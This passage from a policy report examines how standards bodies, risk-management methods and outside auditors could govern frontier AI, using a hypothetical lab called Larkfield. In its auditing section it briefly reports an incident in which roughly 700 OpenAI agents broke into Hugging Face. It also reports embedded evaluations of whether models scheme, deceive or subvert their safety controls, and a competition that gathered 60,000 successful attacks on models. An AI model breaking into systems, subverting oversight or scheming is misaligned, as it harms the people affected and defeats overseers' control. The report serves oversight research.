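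Roberts and Ziosi studied only one case, fairness, and did not choose it as representative, so it is weak evidence for a conclusion about all frontier AI. A committee might agree more easily on the danger of helping novices grow viruses, because hardly anyone defends that, while countries disagree about what fairness means. The committee would still have to agree on how much help is too much. The interviewees' complaints about speed apply at least as strongly to pathogens, because tests for dangerous help are newer than tests for biased hiring.

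The division of labour also creates a legal problem. A standard that cited one edition of CAISI's method would become outdated, as with contracts that cite the Berkeley profile. If it cited whichever edition was latest, an American agency could change the duties of companies in other countries without those countries' consent, and the European Commission would be unlikely to accept that in a listed standard.

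ISO and IEC have a possible solution called a maintenance agency, which updates a document that needs frequent changes, under powers their management boards approve. The committee could keep control of the main text while the agency revised an annex of tests. Members would have to trust the agency with decisions they now vote on, and they would probably argue at length about who should sit on it.

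### A new body, a standing board or the safety institutes

O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung raised the possibility of a separate organisation in a forum post written before NIST published its AI RMF in January 2023. They were concerned with "transformative" AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society fundamentally. They argued that safety rules in the United States often begin as informal practice among experts, become a private body's standard, and then enter the law. Legislators may therefore overlook good AI safety practices if no body turns them into standards in time.

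They wanted researchers to join the existing committees and find out whether those were adequate. If not, they wanted a new body to focus on the dangers of very advanced AI, publish its standards for free, and start or update them very quickly. It would also state how much each standard reduces the worst risks, so that a reader of Larkfield's certificate would know whether the standard was likely to prevent a catastrophe or only to improve record-keeping.

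O'Keefe and colleagues also wanted ANSI to accredit the new body, to give it credibility. They recognised that the usual procedural safeguards, such as open participation and appeals, can cause delay, and hoped for faster versions. They expected the new infrastructure to take several years to build, so it would not help with the models developers are training now.

A commenter who had written an earlier report on AI standards supported the idea but doubted that standards could influence the most advanced companies much. Standards usually spread practices from the leaders to everyone else. The objection is serious for frontier AI, where a committee might do little more than write down what three or four companies already do. It is weaker if those companies' practices differ, because a standard based on the most careful company would still make the others improve.

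Manheim and colleagues propose boards that would maintain standards for how auditors examine AI developers and systems, much as accounting boards maintain the rules for financial reports. They argue that separate, static standards already contradict one another and that no group has the authority to retire obsolete ones. A standing board could retire them and would keep developers, auditors and the affected public involved after the first edition. Larkfield's auditor could then look up the method in force instead of choosing among a dozen proposals.

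A permanent board would not have to assemble new experts and win approval for a new project each time something changed. But Manheim and colleagues' examples, including accounting, aviation and nuclear power, come from fields that change much more slowly than AI. They show that independent boards can maintain standards for decades, but not that a board could keep up with models that change every few months.

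Government institutes that test AI models already have some of the experts such a board would need. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) proposes three groupings of countries through which the institutes could work. The paper's ratings of these groupings are judgments, since none had yet written a standard this way.

| Members | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Suggested use |
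|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 11 signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration, including the United States, the EU, Britain, Japan and South Korea | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| The members of SC 42, the ISO/IEC subcommittee for AI | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability, the study of how models work internally |

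The signatories could move fastest because they are few and fairly like-minded, and they could later submit their texts to SC 42. The institutes would advise their countries' standards bodies, which hold the votes in SC 42. The paper treats the groupings as complementary, so the institutes could agree on an uplift test in months and the wider membership could decide later whether to adopt it.

The last suggestion in the table is odd because it gives interpretability, an immature subject, to the slowest group. The paper notes that NIST listed interpretability among the subjects that still needed basic scientific work, but considered terminology, testing practices and incident response ready and urgent. The institutes also depend on governments that can change their priorities. The American one has changed its name twice since the paper appeared, and most of the others would need a wider mandate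 and more staff to write standards.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of frontier developers, already publishes technical reports that often work like standards in practice, according to Roberts and Ziosi. They say that such groups move faster than the formal bodies and work more closely with developers. The Forum can therefore describe a practice while it is still new, and its members know which tests are feasible. Manheim and colleagues welcome the effort but warn that it could leave industry in control of the standards. The Forum's documents would make good first drafts for a body with independent members. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may be planning something more formal, a Standards Authority for Frontier AI modelled on FINRA (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

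### Who takes part in the committees

SC 42 has grown quickly. In December 2020 it had 31 participating members and 6 published standards, according to ISO. By August 2024 it had 39 participating members and 31 published standards, and Roberts and Ziosi counted 45 participating members in 2025. Each country, whether Rwanda or the United States, has one vote.

Votes are distributed more equally than the capacity to do the work behind them. One interviewee contrasted people whom large technology companies pay to spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society experts who struggle to find five hours. Another estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Delegations from poorer countries are smaller and often abstain. Many standards also cost hundreds of dollars each, as O'Keefe and colleagues note, so a small charity may have to pay to read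 them.

Multinational companies can influence more than one country's vote by placing employees on several national committees. Roberts and Ziosi report that companies still outnumber civil society and academic participants, but industry's share of the drafting can't be calculated because there is no public record of who drafted each ISO/IEC standard. The dispute over who sits on JTC 21 suggests that people would argue even about a published figure.

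Frontier developers do not necessarily share the rest of industry's influence. Interviewees said that OpenAI and several similar companies were largely absent because they had no tradition of standards work and little need for it. Their products work without an ISO standard, and they prefer quicker organisations. If they stay away, SC 42 could write standards for frontier models with too little advice from the people who train them.

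Wider participation also has a drawback. Some interviewees complained that newcomers, unable to attend regularly, reopened questions the group had almost settled. Roberts and Ziosi suggest small, continuing grants for academics and for participants from poorer countries. These would help because people who can afford to attend every meeting have less reason to reopen old arguments.

China wants a larger role in setting international AI standards. Sun Wei, an official at China's market regulator, said that China is leading work on 29 basic AI standards at ISO and IEC and coordinating 49 more for particular industries (付, 2026, *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准*). The basic standards cover subjects such as data governance, safety and trustworthiness. Another official said that European bodies had adopted a data quality standard, ISO/IEC 5259-4, as an important technical reference for checking compliance.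 Both statements come from a Chinese state media report that gives only the officials' account.

A country that leads a project influences the first draft, which often shapes everything that follows. It does not control the result, because ISO/IEC rules require project leaders to set aside their national positions and the other members vote on the outcome. Many of the Chinese projects in the report concern cities, factories and water systems, and have little direct connection to catastrophic risk.

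American officials are nevertheless suspicious. The paper on safety institutes quotes a view that the Chinese government has tried to manipulate international organisations, and suggests direct talks between the two countries to avoid this. But Chinese companies also train very capable models, and China might reject as illegitimate a standard that the United States and its allies wrote without it. SC 42 is slow, but both countries already have a vote there.

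### Evidence that would settle the question

The forum commenter suggested a recurring survey in which experts rate how mature each safety practice is and how urgently it needs a standard. If biologists, developers and outside evaluators gave the same answer about testing before a large training run three years in a row, a committee could safely put that duty in a standard. If they kept changing their minds about how to measure uplift, the method should stay in a document that a small group can revise quickly. The survey would have to include people with no financial interest in the result, because developers might call a cheap practice mature and an expensive one premature.

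Researchers could also measure how quickly institutions respond to each new danger by recording when someone first demonstrated it and when each body changed its text. No body has done well in the few cases so far. The European quality standard took more than three years, and the Berkeley team planned yearly revisions but appears to have missed the second. CAISSI's draft guidance on uplift will be a useful case because researchers can follow it from the start.

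Revising a standard faster helps only if the new text is better. Researchers could test this by asking auditors to apply both the 2023 edition of ISO/IEC 42001 and a more recent, faster document to the records of a later incident, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. If the auditors found the same failures with either text, slow revision would matter less than critics think. If they found them only with the newer one, the case for a faster author would be much stronger. Developers would have to release enough of their records to make the test possible.

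## Whether risk-management standards fit catastrophic AI risk

More frequent revision helps only if a standard's basic process suits the danger. ISO 31000 and the standards that follow it assume that an organisation can list its risks, estimate them and compare the estimates with a stated tolerance. Aircraft makers can do this fairly well. American regulators accept a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing at most once in a billion flight hours, and engineers can estimate from part tests and decades of flight records how close a design comes to that limit. Nobody has comparable records for estimating how likely people are to cause an epidemic with an AI model.

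The three assumptions hold to different degrees for Larkfield, the hypothetical lab whose next model may help novices grow viruses. Larkfield can list biological weapons as a risk, but it cannot know that its list is complete. It can estimate the risk only roughly. No one has set a tolerance for the risk, but if someone did, Larkfield could easily compare its estimate with it.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes 39 unresolved problems, stage by stage through the risk-management process. It attributes each to a lack of scientific or technical consensus, a conflict with established risk-management methods, or a failure to apply agreed practices. Nearly half are conflicts with established methods, about a dozen are failures to apply agreed practices, and fewer than ten come from a lack of consensus. These counts are only a rough guide,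 because the list is not exhaustive and a subject with few entries may be poorly explored. But they suggest that a committee could start on much of the list without waiting for new research.

### The main obstacle at each stage

In the planning stage, developers set limits on what a model can do rather than on how much harm they will accept. Ziosi and colleagues class this as a conflict with established methods, which combine the severity of a harm with its likelihood. British nuclear regulators, for example, treat a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Larkfield's limit of a 10-point increase in novices' success does not measure how many people want to start an epidemic, or how likely they are to start one once they have a virus.

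Developers also measure increases from different baselines. Suppose 35 in 100 novices are forecast to succeed in Larkfield's exercise with its next model, and 30 in 100 succeed with a model that a rival already sells. The increase is 25 points over no model, 21 over Larkfield's last model and 5 over the rival's. Only the last is below Larkfield's limit of 10. If every developer used its rivals' models as the baseline, the danger could grow by a few points at a time without anyone breaching a limit. Ziosi and colleagues regard this mainly as a failure of implementation, and a standard could do much to correct it by specifying one baseline for everyone.

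Risks are harder to identify without past accidents to learn from. Established methods rely on incident reports, but most databases of AI incidents depend on voluntary reports and favour events that attracted attention. They also cannot include a kind of accident that has never happened. Ziosi and colleagues see this as another conflict with established methods.

*Dark Speculation* (2025) makes a more radical objection, arguing that people cannot even conceive of all the relevant events with frontier AI. This goes beyond the situations the economist Frank Knight described, in which people can list the possible events but cannot assign probabilities to them. If the paper is right, no committee can write a requirement that guarantees a complete list. It can still require developers to search, to bring in outsiders and to search again after a surprise. The objection also matters less for Larkfield's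 virus problem, which everybody already recognizes as a risk.

At the analysis stage, developers rely mostly on evaluations, but they have little guidance on how to turn a test score into a probability of harm. Nuclear engineers use a "fault tree" to trace an accident back to its possible causes and an "event tree" to follow a failure forward to its possible consequences. Researchers have begun to build similar models of AI risk, including nine for cyberattacks. But these rely on evaluations that are unreliable, because an AI model may score much lower in a test than it would with more attempts, more computing time or better tools. Ziosi and colleagues attribute the difficulty of designing valid tests to a lack of consensus. More than half of the problems they attribute to that cause occur at the analysis stage, so new research is most needed there.

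Inconsistency is the main obstacle when developers compare the results with their criteria. Some treat a threshold as a reason to stop, others as a signal to add safeguards. Many also leave out a safety margin, although the EU's Code of Practice requires one. Ziosi and colleagues call this a failure to apply known practice. Adding up different risks is harder. If Larkfield's model fell just within the limits for viruses, cyberattacks and manipulation, there would be no agreed way to judge whether the total risk was acceptable.

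Established practice in risk treatment prefers a safe design to a guard, and a guard to a warning. For an AI model, the closest equivalent to a safe design is keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data. Early evidence suggests that this works for complex scientific knowledge but not for simpler tendencies such as toxicity. Developers can also train a finished model to "unlearn" a subject, but attackers can often restore the knowledge with a little more training. Filters and refusals are weak guards too. One public competition collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies. Most of the obstacles at this stage are conflicts with established methods, since a developer cannot rank its safeguards by effectiveness without knowing in advance which will work.

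### A borrowed method for finding hazards

Engineers in aviation, rail and car-making use Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find how complex systems can become unsafe even when no part breaks. Frontier developers could use it too. According to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025), developers' frameworks mention workshops and expert forecasts but describe no systematic way of finding hazards.

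An analyst using STPA first lists the losses to avoid and the conditions that could lead to them. The analyst then draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, including managers, software and AI agents. For each command in the diagram, the analyst asks how it could cause harm if it isn't given, is given wrongly, comes at the wrong time, or lasts too long or not long enough. Finally, the analyst works out what could cause each of these problems.

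At Larkfield, one such command is the safety director's order to halt a release. The director might not give the order after a bad virus test, might halt a security update by mistake, might act only after customers have the model, or might lift the halt before anyone has fixed the problem. The analyst would then look for reasons, such as the test team sending its results to a shared inbox that the director reads once a week. Testing the model would never reveal that fault, because it is in the organisation.

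Mylius tried STPA on a hypothetical AI agent that does research at an AI developer and might leak the company's secrets. Mylius identified causes that unstructured analysis may miss, and recommends using STPA to complement or check capability thresholds and evaluations. But the trial does not answer the objection in *Dark Speculation*, because it started from hazards that an earlier threat analysis had supplied. STPA is better at showing how a known hazard could get past a company's defences than at finding unknown hazards.

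The method takes a lot of work, though companies can start small. Mylius cites a Google pilot on service reliability in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects. Correcting these early would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes cost, rather than value, as the main constraint on using this kind of analysis. AI models could do some of the work, as Mylius suggests, but the 2026 paper applies STPA to such tools and finds new hazards in them, such as a tool sending out a safety report that contains unresolved errors.

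A standard could require developers to use STPA or an equally systematic method. An auditor could then ask for the diagram, the list of unsafe commands and the changes that followed.

### What standards and safety frameworks each lack

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and standards on product safety and medical devices. It finds useful features in both the frameworks and the standards.

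| Subject | What the frameworks offer | What the standards offer |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Channels for reporting breaches and, at some companies, serious incidents; tests by outsiders | Top management answers for risk, a separate body oversees it, and staff get enough resources |
| Limits | Thresholds for particular dangers, such as weapons and cyberattacks | Reasons for each limit, and a link to likelihood and consequences |
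| Finding risks | A ready-made list of severe dangers | A broad search that also records the limits of people's knowledge |
| Analysis | Quick tests that trigger deeper ones; tests with the extra tools that users may add | Several methods used together, a check of existing safeguards, and an estimate of the risk |
| Decisions | Definite outcomes, such as "stop development" | Comparison with the limits both before and after treatment, with records |
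| Treatment | Safeguards specific to AI, such as filters against misuse and release in stages | A justified plan and a check of the risk that remains |

The entries describe a tendency, but some frameworks already do what the standards call for. Microsoft, for example, compares risks before and after it adds safeguards. The companies may also do more internally than they publish.

The medical-device standard, ISO 14971, contains a rule that AI developers could adopt almost unchanged. A manufacturer may reuse the risk analysis of a similar device only after systematically examining how the differences could create hazards. Some AI developers also use comparable models to decide which tests a new one needs, but it is unclear whether they examine the differences as systematically. Under such a rule, Larkfield could not skip the virus exercise just because its last model raised success by only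 4 points. It would have to show that the new model's differences did not make that result out of date, which would be very hard after a much larger training run.

Ziosi and colleagues (2025) recommend that future standards combine the two approaches. Most of the additions are straightforward, such as giving staff enough resources or recording the reasons for a decision. Linking thresholds to risk is much harder, because somebody has to work out how many deaths a 10-point increase implies.

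### From a tolerance to a required safeguard

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers start by setting a risk tolerance, preferably a maximum probability of a given amount of harm per year. If a developer cannot quantify the harm, it describes a scenario in words and sets a maximum probability for that scenario. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues work at SaferAI, which assesses how AI companies manage risk.

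The developer then builds a risk model, a step-by-step account of how its AI model could lead to the harm, with an estimate for each step. The estimates can come from surveys of specialists, who might be asked which hacking task an AI model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's chance of success by 10 percentage points.

The developer derives two thresholds from the risk model. A "key risk indicator" is a measurable sign of danger, such as novices' success in the virus exercise. A "key control indicator" is a measurable sign that safeguards work, such as the share of harmful requests that the filters stop. If the risk indicator crosses its threshold, the control indicator must reach its own. Once Larkfield has chosen a risk tolerance and one of the thresholds, the risk model determines the other. If Larkfield cannot get its safeguards to the required threshold, it has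 to hold back the AI model until it can.

Larkfield could do most of this before the final training run, including forecasting which safeguards it will need. During and after training, it would only have to measure the indicators and look for dangers it had missed. This reduces delays and means managers set the thresholds before they know the results.

Campos and colleagues want regulators to set the risk tolerance through a democratic process, as they do in aviation. Until then, they say, developers should state their own, consult the public and justify any departure from the norms of other industries. Their proposal goes further than the Berkeley profile, under which limits should reflect society's view of unacceptable risk but need not be expressed as a probability. A developer that states no tolerance still accepts some level of risk through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders cannot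 see what that level is.

The method depends on the estimates in the risk model. If they are very uncertain, the thresholds derived from them will be too.

### An invented example: an estimate on both sides of the tolerance

Suppose Larkfield will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that someone uses its model to cause an epidemic that kills more than 1,000 people. All the figures here are invented. The researchers multiply four estimates, two of which they cannot agree on, and assume that results from the harmless exercise carry over to a real virus.

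| Estimate | Optimistic | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|
| People who seriously try each year | 2 | 20 |
| Share of them who get past the safeguards | 2% | 2% |
| Extra chance that such a person grows the virus because of the model | 25% | 25% |
| Chance that the virus then causes an epidemic that large | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| **Risk per year** | **1 in 100,000** | **1 in 1,000** |

The two results differ by a factor of 100. Larkfield's tolerance is between them, so its risk could be a tenth of the level it accepts or ten times that level.

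If the two columns are equally likely to be right, the average risk is about 1 in 2,000, five times the tolerance, because the pessimistic case contributes nearly all of it. Reporting a middle figure of 1 in 10,000, which matches the tolerance exactly, would therefore be misleading.

How effective the safeguards need to be is just as uncertain. Larkfield would stay within its tolerance if 20% of the people who tried got past the safeguards on the optimistic figures, but only 0.2% on the pessimistic ones. To be 95% confident of a rate that low, testers would have to make about 1,500 independent attempts without success, and even that would be weak evidence if real attackers were cleverer than the testers.

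The example also shows that a capability threshold alone gives little information about risk. If Larkfield kept the increase to 10 points, its risk would be between 1 in 250,000 and 1 in 2,500. The limit that looked cautious might therefore allow up to four times the risk Larkfield says it accepts.

A standard could not determine which column is right, but it could require Larkfield to record both results and the reasons for every estimate, and to let qualified outsiders challenge them. Without these requirements, a researcher under pressure could change one figure and bring the risk within the tolerance. The standard could also require Larkfield to decide in advance what to do if the range crossed the tolerance. The cautious rule is to act on the pessimistic figure until better evidence arrives. This would serve the same purpose as the safety margin in the EU's Code.

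The standard could also require Larkfield to find out which missing fact would settle whether the risk exceeds 1 in 10,000. Here, that fact is how many people seriously try each year. If only 2 do, the risk is at most 1 in 10,000 even on the pessimistic view of epidemics, and if 20 do, it is at least that even on the optimistic view. Larkfield could look for better information about this number in the records of its last model or ask the security services.

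In the meantime, Larkfield could choose an option acceptable in both columns. If it released the model only to vetted laboratories, and this cut serious attempts by 90%, the risk would be between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000. Planners for climate change and natural disasters use a similar approach, called robust decision-making, in which they test each option against many possible futures. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) point out that robust decision-making remains largely untested for frontier AI.

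Developers could reasonably object that a cautious rule would block almost anything, because a pessimist can always think of a worse figure. Larkfield's critics might say that 200 people would try, and nobody could prove them wrong. A standard would need to constrain critics' estimates too, for example by asking a panel of specialists for a range and requiring critics to give reasons for going outside it. Officials and customers might also mistake the result for a measurement when it is an informed guess. But without the numbers, Larkfield would still have to decide whether to release the model under the same uncertainty, and outsiders would have less to criticise.

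An auditor could check that Larkfield had done all this without knowing the true risk, though not whether the tolerance itself was reasonable.

### How published frameworks score

Developers' own frameworks are still far from this method. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the published frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria derived from the work of Campos and colleagues. It scored each criterion from 0% to 100% and weighted four areas equally in the total. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%.

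| Area | Lowest score | Median | Highest score | Score for combining the companies' best practices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 7% | 16% | 32% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and comparing them with limits | 5% | 17% | 28% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 5% | 21% | 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 7% | 20% | 49% | 75% |

The last column shows that a company that copied the best existing practice on every governance criterion would score 75%. Most companies could therefore improve a great deal by adopting their competitors' practices, for example by appointing a senior risk officer, a criterion on which the median score was zero. In risk analysis, copying the best existing practice would yield a score of only 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that some of the necessary methods may not exist yet, which fits the finding that most of the missing science concerns risk analysis.

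Some of the lowest scores were for tasks that the rest of the process depends on. Nine companies scored zero for commitments to look for unknown risks, and the other three scored no more than 10%. Every company scored below 25% for defining a risk tolerance, and none expressed one as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI described severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not say what probability of such harm it would accept. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%.

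Like the Berkeley team's grades, the study is open to the objection that it measures documents rather than conduct. Stelling and colleagues accept this and cite xAI, which released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the usual summary of a model's tests and limits, although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. They also acknowledge that they graded whether a commitment exists, not how good it is.

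They reply that outsiders have little else to go on without independent audits, and that laws in California and the EU now rely on the documents. Yet most of the companies use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like a pause. Their reply gives a good reason to use the study as a measure of accountability, but no reason to treat its scores as a ranking of how safe the companies are.

The choice of criteria is open to a different criticism, because SaferAI designed the method and then scored companies on how closely they followed it. Campos, Papadatos and Murray worked on both papers. SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, and say that their criteria come from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They have published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores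 so that others can check them.

Publishing the reasoning helps readers catch unfair marks, but it does not show that the criteria were right. The companies' ranking depends on those criteria. If governance did not count, OpenAI would overtake Anthropic, and G42 would drop from third to fifth. The generally low marks are more robust. No company reached 50% in any of the four areas, so reweighting the areas could not raise any company's overall mark to 50%.

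Stelling and colleagues scored Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, at 21% to 20%, but other graders have ranked Google DeepMind higher. AI Lab Watch, an independent scorecard, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, and the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index put them in the same order. Both of these graders count things that a framework does not contain, such as published safety research, so their results can differ from Stelling and colleagues' without either being wrong.

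The grades are also out of date for at least one company. Stelling and colleagues used Anthropic's framework of May 2025, and in February 2026 Anthropic replaced it with a version that dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Anthropic published its reasons at length. Other companies had weakened their frameworks with less explanation while the study was under way. Google DeepMind's earlier framework described a threshold for the pace of AI research, for example twice the rate of 2020 to 2024, but the next version referred only to "historical rates". xAI changed "would" to "may" in several statements about its own actions. Readers could find these changes only by comparing the two versions of each framework line by line. Without any new science, a standard could require developers to publish a list of changes with the reason for each.

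## Who is fit to audit an AI developer

Someone outside the company would have to check, among other things, that such a list of changes was complete. At the hypothetical lab Larkfield, an outside examiner would need the competence to judge whether the virus exercise was well designed, access to the original results, and enough independence to report a finding that could delay a profitable launch. The main candidates are accredited certification bodies, accounting firms, specialist AI evaluators and government institutes.

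Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, points out that the White House accord calls for outside assessments without defining who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could both keep their promise under the accord even if one commissioned a far more rigorous assessment than the other. In one of Desai's examples, an assessment firm agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report on controls it had helped design.

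Desai wants assessors to meet minimum qualifications, use open methods, disclose conflicts of interest and have the quality of their work independently checked. Schellman sells accredited AI audits, as the article discloses, and it certified Anthropic, one of the accord's signatories, to ISO/IEC 42001. If Anthropic hired Schellman again for the accord, Schellman might have to criticise a management system it had already certified. This does not make Desai's criticism wrong, but it is a good example of the conflicts that the accord does not address.

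### What certifiers have to prove

Certification bodies work under the strictest rules of the four candidates. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers, allows a certifier to take payment from the companies it judges but treats this as a threat to impartiality. The certifier must identify such threats and show how it removes or reduces them. It may not sell advice on management systems. If it has carried out Larkfield's internal audits, it must wait at least two years before it certifies Larkfield.

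ISO/IEC 42006 sets additional rules for certifiers that audit companies against ISO/IEC 42001. It covers what the audit team must know about AI and how much time an audit needs. The rules on time protect careful certifiers from being undercut. Without them, a certifier offering Larkfield a two-day audit could easily win the contract from one that insisted on ten days, and two days would leave time to check very few samples.

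Accreditation bodies such as ANAB and its British counterpart, UKAS, enforce these rules by examining a certifier's procedures and files and watching some of its auditors at work. They can suspend or withdraw the certifier's accreditation. No comparable system exists for people who test frontier models.

But the rules concern competence in auditing a management system, and neither standard requires a certifier to employ anyone who can test a model for dangerous abilities. A certifier's auditor could confirm that Larkfield ran the virus exercise before release and that the right manager signed the result. The same auditor might not notice that the testers had given the novices a weaker version of the model, or had stopped before the novices learned to use it well. Certifiers may bring in technical experts to fill this gap, but they don't have to. A certifier's access also depends on the scope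 of the certificate, which Larkfield helps to define.

### Accountants and AIUC-1

Accounting firms have long experience of examining confidential records and testing internal controls. A large firm also has thousands of clients, so it could afford to lose Larkfield. Its weaknesses are technical skill and a potential conflict of interest, since it may hope to sell consulting work to the same company. Accountants and certifiers also overlap, since EY CertifyPoint, which issued Google's quality-management certificate, belongs to the accounting group EY.

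The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) have combined the two kinds of skill in a joint offering, which Desai calls a promising step. It pairs a SOC 2 examination, in which an accountant reports on a company's controls over matters such as security and privacy, with certification to AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. The certification includes quarterly technical tests of the agents, whereas an ISO/IEC 42001 certifier may return only once a year.

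A bank could use the offering to learn a good deal about an agent it wanted to buy. The offering is less suited to Larkfield's main problem, because Larkfield decides whether to train a much larger model long before there is an agent to test.

AIUC's interest in insurance could help with independence. An insurer that pays for accidents has a financial reason to want an honest audit, and could charge less to businesses that build on audited models. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues support this idea in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), but think it works best for the ordinary risks of using AI. Insurers struggle to price the most uncertain dangers of developing frontier models, and some have begun to exclude harm from AI altogether.

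### Evaluators inside OpenAI

Specialist evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research design and run tests of AI models, so they have much of the technical skill that certifiers and accountants lack, but their access to models has been limited. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators in late 2025 could use a model only as an ordinary customer could, and companies sometimes did not name the evaluators they had used.

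Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why tests of a finished model are not enough. The worst loss-of-control risks may arise while a company is using the model internally, long before release. Safety also depends on the procedures around the model, such as whether the company monitors every use of it. Apollo adds that the problem behind the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents arose much earlier in development, so tests of the final version could not have caught it. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it made this argument, which does not depend on who does the evaluating.

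METR's investigation of the break-in, published in August 2026, shows how much an outsider can learn from inside information. METR estimated that about 700 agents had joined the attack and assessed their apparent motives, which nobody could have done by testing OpenAI's public products. However, METR knew what to look for because the incident had already happened, so its success does not show that an auditor would have found the weakness beforehand.

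In September, after Anthropic pledged to admit independent evaluators, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The published terms cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, disputes and publication, none of which the accord covers.

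The assignments are fairly narrow. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to subvert their own safety training or controls, or those of their successors. The team will examine training, evaluations and internal use, and whether anyone could detect the relevant reasoning. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of how well OpenAI's own evaluations capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

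Critics say that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages, and that Apollo can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, the staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that interviews with employees help outsiders find their blind spots.

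The restriction on conversations matters most when an employee has bad news. Suppose a junior tester at Larkfield knows that a colleague discarded the worst result of the virus exercise. Under similar rules, the tester could not tell an evaluator without Larkfield finding out, and might well keep quiet. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Nightingale's researchers warned the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

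OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations. It expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Its head of frontier assurance, Lama Ahmad, said the evaluators have deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. Apollo also obtained the right to explain its working conditions and their limits publicly, which helps readers judge how much weight to give a reassuring result.

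Apollo has worked with OpenAI on several studies, including tests of training methods meant to stop models from scheming. Joint research is not consultancy, and it gave Apollo knowledge that few other outsiders have. But Apollo may now have to assess methods it helped to test. Under the rules for certifiers, a certifier in a similar position would at least have to explain how it managed the threat to its impartiality.

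In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that OpenAI presents the pilots as a way of meeting its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible but thinks the pilots fall well short of Altman's promise. The four organisations appear to be the only outside examiners that a signatory had publicly linked to the accord by 6 December 2026. The commitments that Stan lists from the White House statement include the deadline for hiring an auditor but don't name any auditors.

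### Government testers

Government institutes have access that few private evaluators can match. The US testing centre, then called CAISI, can examine models before release, including versions with reduced safeguards, and can do so in classified settings, according to JBizNews' *Tech Giants Open AI Models to Government Vetting Before Public Launch*. Axios reports that the centre's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from 2024 and that both companies have since updated them.

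Brundage and colleagues report that, in these tests, the American centre and Britain's AI Security Institute found safety problems that developers fixed before release. Neither body depends on fees from the developers, but their access rests on voluntary agreements, and political pressure could affect their work.

Brundage and colleagues also doubt that governments could hire enough specialists to audit every frontier developer, and they worry about giving one institution too much power over AI. They propose that private auditors do most of the work while governments set minimum requirements and punish negligent or misleading audits.

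| Candidate | Competence | Access | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification bodies | Good at checking processes and records; no duty to have skill in testing models | Set by the scope of the certificate | The developer pays, but an accreditation body supervises |
| Accounting firms | Good at controls and evidence; need partners to test models | Used to confidential records; little practice with frontier models | The developer pays; large firms have many other clients but may sell consulting |
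| Specialist evaluators | Good at testing models; less practice in auditing whole companies | Sometimes deep, but negotiated case by case | Depend on developers' goodwill; no established accreditation |
| Government institutes | Good at testing models and at weapons risks; limited staff | Models before release, by voluntary agreement | No fees from developers; open to political pressure |

None of the four could audit Larkfield well alone. Brundage and colleagues suggest joint teams, such as a large professional firm with specialist evaluators as subcontractors. One lead auditor would be responsible for the scope and conclusions, so that the biologists and the accountants could not each assume the other had checked the virus results.

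### Four levels of assurance

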